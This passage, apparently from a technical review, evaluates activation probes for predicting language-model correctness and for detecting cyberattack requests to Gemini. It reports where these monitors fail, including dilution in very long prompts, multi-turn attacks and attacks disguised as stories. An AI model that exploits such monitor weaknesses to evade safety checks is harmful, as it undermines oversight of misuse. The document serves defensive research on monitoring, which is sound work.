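| City's country | Unusual examples | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
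| MMLU | New option labels | 0.707 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| MMLU | Distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter | Longer passage | 0.626 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter | New wording | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |
| **Average** | | 0.723 | 0.714 | 0.781 | 0.745 | 0.862 |

Huang and colleagues report that counterfactual simulation outperformed earlier methods by an average of 13.84%. The averages in the table show that this means percentage points of AUROC, with confidence at 0.723 and counterfactual simulation at 0.862. The ordinary probe did slightly worse than confidence.

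On data from before the shift, the ordinary probe had an average AUROC of 0.883 and counterfactual simulation had 0.904. On the price task, the probe scored higher, at 0.955 against 0.907. Changing the currency sign lowered the probe's AUROC by 33 points and counterfactual simulation's by 5.

About half of the improvement over the ordinary probe came from choosing a better site. Moving the same kind of probe to the causal variable raised the average from 0.714 to 0.781. This made almost no difference for MMLU and Harry Potter, where the variable is already at the last prompt token. The rest of the improvement came from replacing the probe with swaps. After the currency change, even the probe at the causal variable fell to 0.693, presumably because training on correctness labels let it learn other features there.

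Part of counterfactual simulation's gain also depends on extracting the final answer from the reply. A version that compared only the first tokens averaged 0.810, and on the currency change it scored 0.624, no better than the ordinary probe. The baselines look better if you pick the best one for each shift. On the longer Harry Potter passages, for example, confidence in the answer tokens scored 0.931, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.860.

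The city task gives some evidence that counterfactual simulation works under larger shifts. Before the question about a city, the prompt shows two other cities with their country. The model was right 89% of the time when both examples were in Vietnam and 72% when both were in Suriname. The confidence score's AUROC fell from 0.903 with the Vietnam examples to 0.693 with the Suriname ones, while counterfactual simulation's barely changed, from 0.932 to 0.931.

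### What the method requires

Counterfactual simulation works only if someone already knows roughly how the model solves the task. For MMLU, Huang and colleagues knew only that the model picks a position among the options, not how it works out the answer to a question about law or algebra, and the method's advantage there was small or absent. On GSM8K, where probes trained on trivia failed, there is no single rule to check, because each word problem needs different steps. The method also requires answers that can be right or wrong. An agent's choice whether to leak a secret has no correct answer in this sense, and a researcher would first have to find a variable that controls the leak. The Harry Potter task comes closest to such a choice.

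It also needs the model's reply to the new prompt to determine the expected answer after a swap, so it isn't strictly a forecast. Generating that reply took up to 98 tokens in the price task. Each check then requires k further runs, and Huang and colleagues didn't try the method on a 70B model because of the computation required. All ten shift tests used the same 8B model. Value probing and the probe at the causal site can run before the model answers, but they transferred less well. The value obtained by value probing could serve as a forecast of the answer, since a failed check implies "no", but Huang and colleagues tested only predictions of correctness.

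One advantage is that neither new method needs wrong answers for training. An operator whose model rarely fails could still use them.

Huang and colleagues found that sites where more swaps gave the expected answer usually predicted correctness better, but some early-layer sites had strong causal effects and still predicted poorly. They suggest that the model computes the variables at these early sites easily whether or not its final answer is right. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) applies the same method to a model's verdicts on computer programs. It similarly notes that a successful swap shows that a part of the activation controls the verdict, but the verdict may be wrong.

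Swaps can also mislead researchers about the mechanism. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that swaps often push activations outside the model's normal range, and that such activations can trigger otherwise dormant computations. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted alternative pathways in models and found that swaps could give the expected answer through them. Measuring how unusual the new activation was did not reveal which successes came from the planted pathways. These problems weaken the argument that the method has found the real mechanism and will therefore keep working under other shifts. They don't invalidate the AUROCs in the table, which Huang and colleagues measured against actual right and wrong answers.

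### Probes on sparse features

If the causal variable is unknown, a probe could choose from a list of features that another method has extracted. A sparse autoencoder, which Tatsat and Shater used in their study of tool calls, produces such a list. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long vector z, in which most entries are zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild h as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

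h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b.

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a model's activations accurately and is penalized for using many features at once. People can often describe in words what activates a feature, such as mentions of living rooms. A probe that uses only a few of these features might be less able to learn shortcuts.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes trained on sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 9B, using 113 datasets. For each dataset, they picked the features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on only those features. The probes classified text that the model was reading and did not predict its answers.

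On average, ordinary logistic regression on the activations transferred better than the sparse probe across eight datasets, each with a shifted test set of 300 examples. Two of the test sets were harder versions of standard tests of grammar and of whether one statement follows from another. Three had text in another language, and three had altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The comparison used only one autoencoder, with about 131,000 features, so the sparse probe might have done better with a different one.

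A sparse probe can fail when a feature it relies on is narrower than its description suggests. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature was not active on the French phrase at all. The feature mostly responds to English, which a description such as "mentions of living rooms" leaves out.

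Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model rank the features by relevance, so they could drop those that looked like shortcuts. On two of the three datasets where they tried this, keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC on shifted data, by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains are small compared with the losses from the shift, so they conclude that the main problem is that the relevant features don't carry over, rather than that the probe relies on shortcuts.

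Newer results mostly confirm that sparse autoencoders are a poor basis for probes. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations whose true features are known. Ordinary probes detected these features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. This test was in-distribution, but it rules out one explanation for the earlier results, that autoencoders did poorly because nobody knew which features the model really had.

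Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that linear probes and sparse autoencoders both fail when familiar concepts occur in new combinations. They reason that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. If only a few concepts are active at a time, a nonlinear method can in principle recover them from far fewer dimensions than a linear probe needs. For a million concepts with 100 active, they estimate that the nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one 20,000, while a typical model has 4,096. These figures come from formulas that hold only up to an unknown constant, which the calculation sets to 1, so they indicate a large gap but not its exact size.

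A probe can fail on new combinations of concepts even when there are enough dimensions to represent each concept separately. Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the shift with three concepts. The training data pair the first with the second and the second with the third, while the test data pair the first with the third. If each concept has its own coordinate and the probe is trained to detect the first, the training activations are (1, 1, 0), labeled 1, and (0, 1, 1), labeled 0. A difference-of-means probe then has the direction (1, 0, −1), so the third concept lowers its score for the first. The test activation, (1, 0, 1), falls exactly on the boundary. Training on more varied combinations would fix this without a nonlinear method.

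Their proposed alternative keeps the list of directions but drops the encoder. For every new activation, it searches for the few directions that best rebuild it:

minimize ½‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the columns of D are the directions and λ sets the penalty on nonzero entries. With the true directions, this recovered the concepts almost perfectly in artificial data, even in new combinations. With directions from a sparse autoencoder it did not, because many of them pointed the wrong way. Learning good directions remains unsolved when there are many concepts. On real activations, the method beat ordinary probing for Pythia 70M, a very small model. For Gemma 2 2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues report an advantage over sparse autoencoders on all eight datasets, which is a lower bar.

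### From short prompts to very long ones

The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They don't predict the model's choices, so their results apply only by analogy to probes that do. The analogy is closest for probes that combine scores from many tokens, such as those that monitor long reasoning. It is weaker for a probe that reads only the last prompt token, because that probe has just one score, though a long prompt may also change the activation at that token.

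The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 3 and every other token scores −1. A 100-token prompt that contains a 50-token request averages 1, and the probe flags it. If the same request is in a 900,000-token prompt, the average is almost exactly −1.

An attention probe uses learned weights instead:

score = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ),

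where yⱼ is the processed activation at token j, and q and v are learned vectors. This helps, but the ordinary tokens can still win by their number. If each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 50 harmful tokens have 99.9% of the total weight in the short prompt and only about 5% in the long one.

Taking the highest token score removes the dilution, but each additional token adds another chance of a false alarm, as each additional call does for an agent. If each ordinary token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of triggering an alarm.

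The researchers selected a compromise design for further tests, which computes the weighted average within every window of ten neighboring tokens and takes the highest of these averages. The rest of a long text therefore doesn't dilute a harmful passage, and a single odd token is less likely to trigger an alarm.

The table shows error rates at thresholds the researchers set using short prompts. They trained every probe except the last on only short prompts and multi-turn conversations.

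| Probe | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention training, highest tokens | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Attention, highest window average | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
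| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% |

Changing how the probe combines scores let it catch nearly all the long attacks that the ordinary attention probe missed. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. The selected design's results may be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose it after comparing results on the test data.

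The ordinary attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts, so with a lower threshold it might also have caught many more attacks without raising too many false alarms.

Handling the other shifts still required suitable training data. The researchers trained on multi-turn conversations, both malicious and harmless, and on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Even so, the selected probe missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. It also missed 42% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, which the training data did not include. The probes that missed few of these rewritten attacks did so by flagging many harmless prompts.

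Combining a probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reduced the estimated overall error further, to below that of either alone, though the error bars were wide. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the prompts, to Flash. But if the probe is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar kind of prompt, Flash never receives that prompt and can't correct the mistake.
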